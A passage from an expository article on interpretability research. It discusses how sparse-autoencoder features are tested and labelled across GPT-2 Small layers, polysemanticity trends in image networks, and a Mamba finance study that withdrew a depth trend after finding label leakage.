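Kissane and colleagues tested two simpler descriptions of this feature. In random repeated text, it fired only where "board" was due to repeat, so it does not respond to every repeated sequence. After "fingernails on a chalk", it fired only if "chalkboard" had appeared earlier, so it does not respond whenever "board" is likely to come next. Few raters could run such tests on every feature. The improvement in Liu and colleagues' layer 18 scores is also evidence that some features need more than a quick look.

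Abstractness alone does not explain the pattern in GPT-2 Small. Kissane and colleagues found the most abstract features in the middle layers, yet layer 11 has one of the lowest rates. Features there may be hard to label because they mainly affect the next token, or the SAE may have found worse directions. A study could separate these explanations by training several SAEs per layer, mixing features from all layers in random order without revealing their depth, and including features with known labels from each layer.

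### Layer trends outside transformers

Results from other kinds of network are a poor guide to transformers. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) compared two stages of a convolutional image network. Units in the later stage were more polysemantic, with a median score above the earlier stage's 75th percentile. The earlier units tended to respond to textures such as fur and stripes, and the later ones to object parts and other complex patterns. The paper takes this as evidence that networks pack abstract concepts into fewer neurons, but *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports that superposition in transformers is greatest in the early layers.

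A more striking trend turned out to be an artefact. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, withdrew their own earlier finding that polysemantic features give way to monosemantic ones with depth. They had studied a six-layer Mamba, a model that updates a running state instead of using attention, trained on stock-market data. They measured whether each SAE feature was specific to one of three market states (rising, falling or sideways):

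normalised entropy = −Σ p(s) ln p(s) ÷ ln 3

Here p(s) is the feature's firing rate in state s divided by the sum of its rates in all three states. The result is 0 if a feature fires in only one state and 1 if it fires equally often in all three. The researchers called a feature polysemantic above 0.70 and monosemantic below 0.30. Their earlier version reported 251 polysemantic features in layer 1 and 66 monosemantic features in layer 5.

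The market labels had leaked into the model in two ways. Some of the variables that defined the labels were also among the model's inputs, and the model was trained partly to predict the labels. With both leaks, a classifier using SAE features identified the market state with an F1 of 1.00. With either leak alone, F1 was no more than about 0.40, and with neither it was 0.398. A simple classifier using the raw inputs scored 0.435, and one using SAE features from an untrained Mamba scored 0.364.

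With the leaks removed, the trend disappeared. Each layer had 67 to 69 live features, of which 64 to 68 counted as polysemantic and at most one as monosemantic. The average entropy was between 0.94 and 0.97 in every layer.

Roy and colleagues also blame the cut-offs, because a small change can give a feature a different label. A feature whose firing rates are split 70%, 20% and 10% between the three states has an entropy of 0.73 and counts as polysemantic. With a split of 75%, 15% and 10%, the entropy is 0.67 and the feature falls into the middle category. They now report continuous measures, which also vary little across layers.

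Their measure also differs from the definition of monosemantic used here. A feature that fires only on days with unusually heavy trading has one meaning, but it counts as polysemantic under their measure if such days are equally common in all three market states. Even the corrected result therefore shows only that the features are not specific to a market state, not how many of them have a single meaning.
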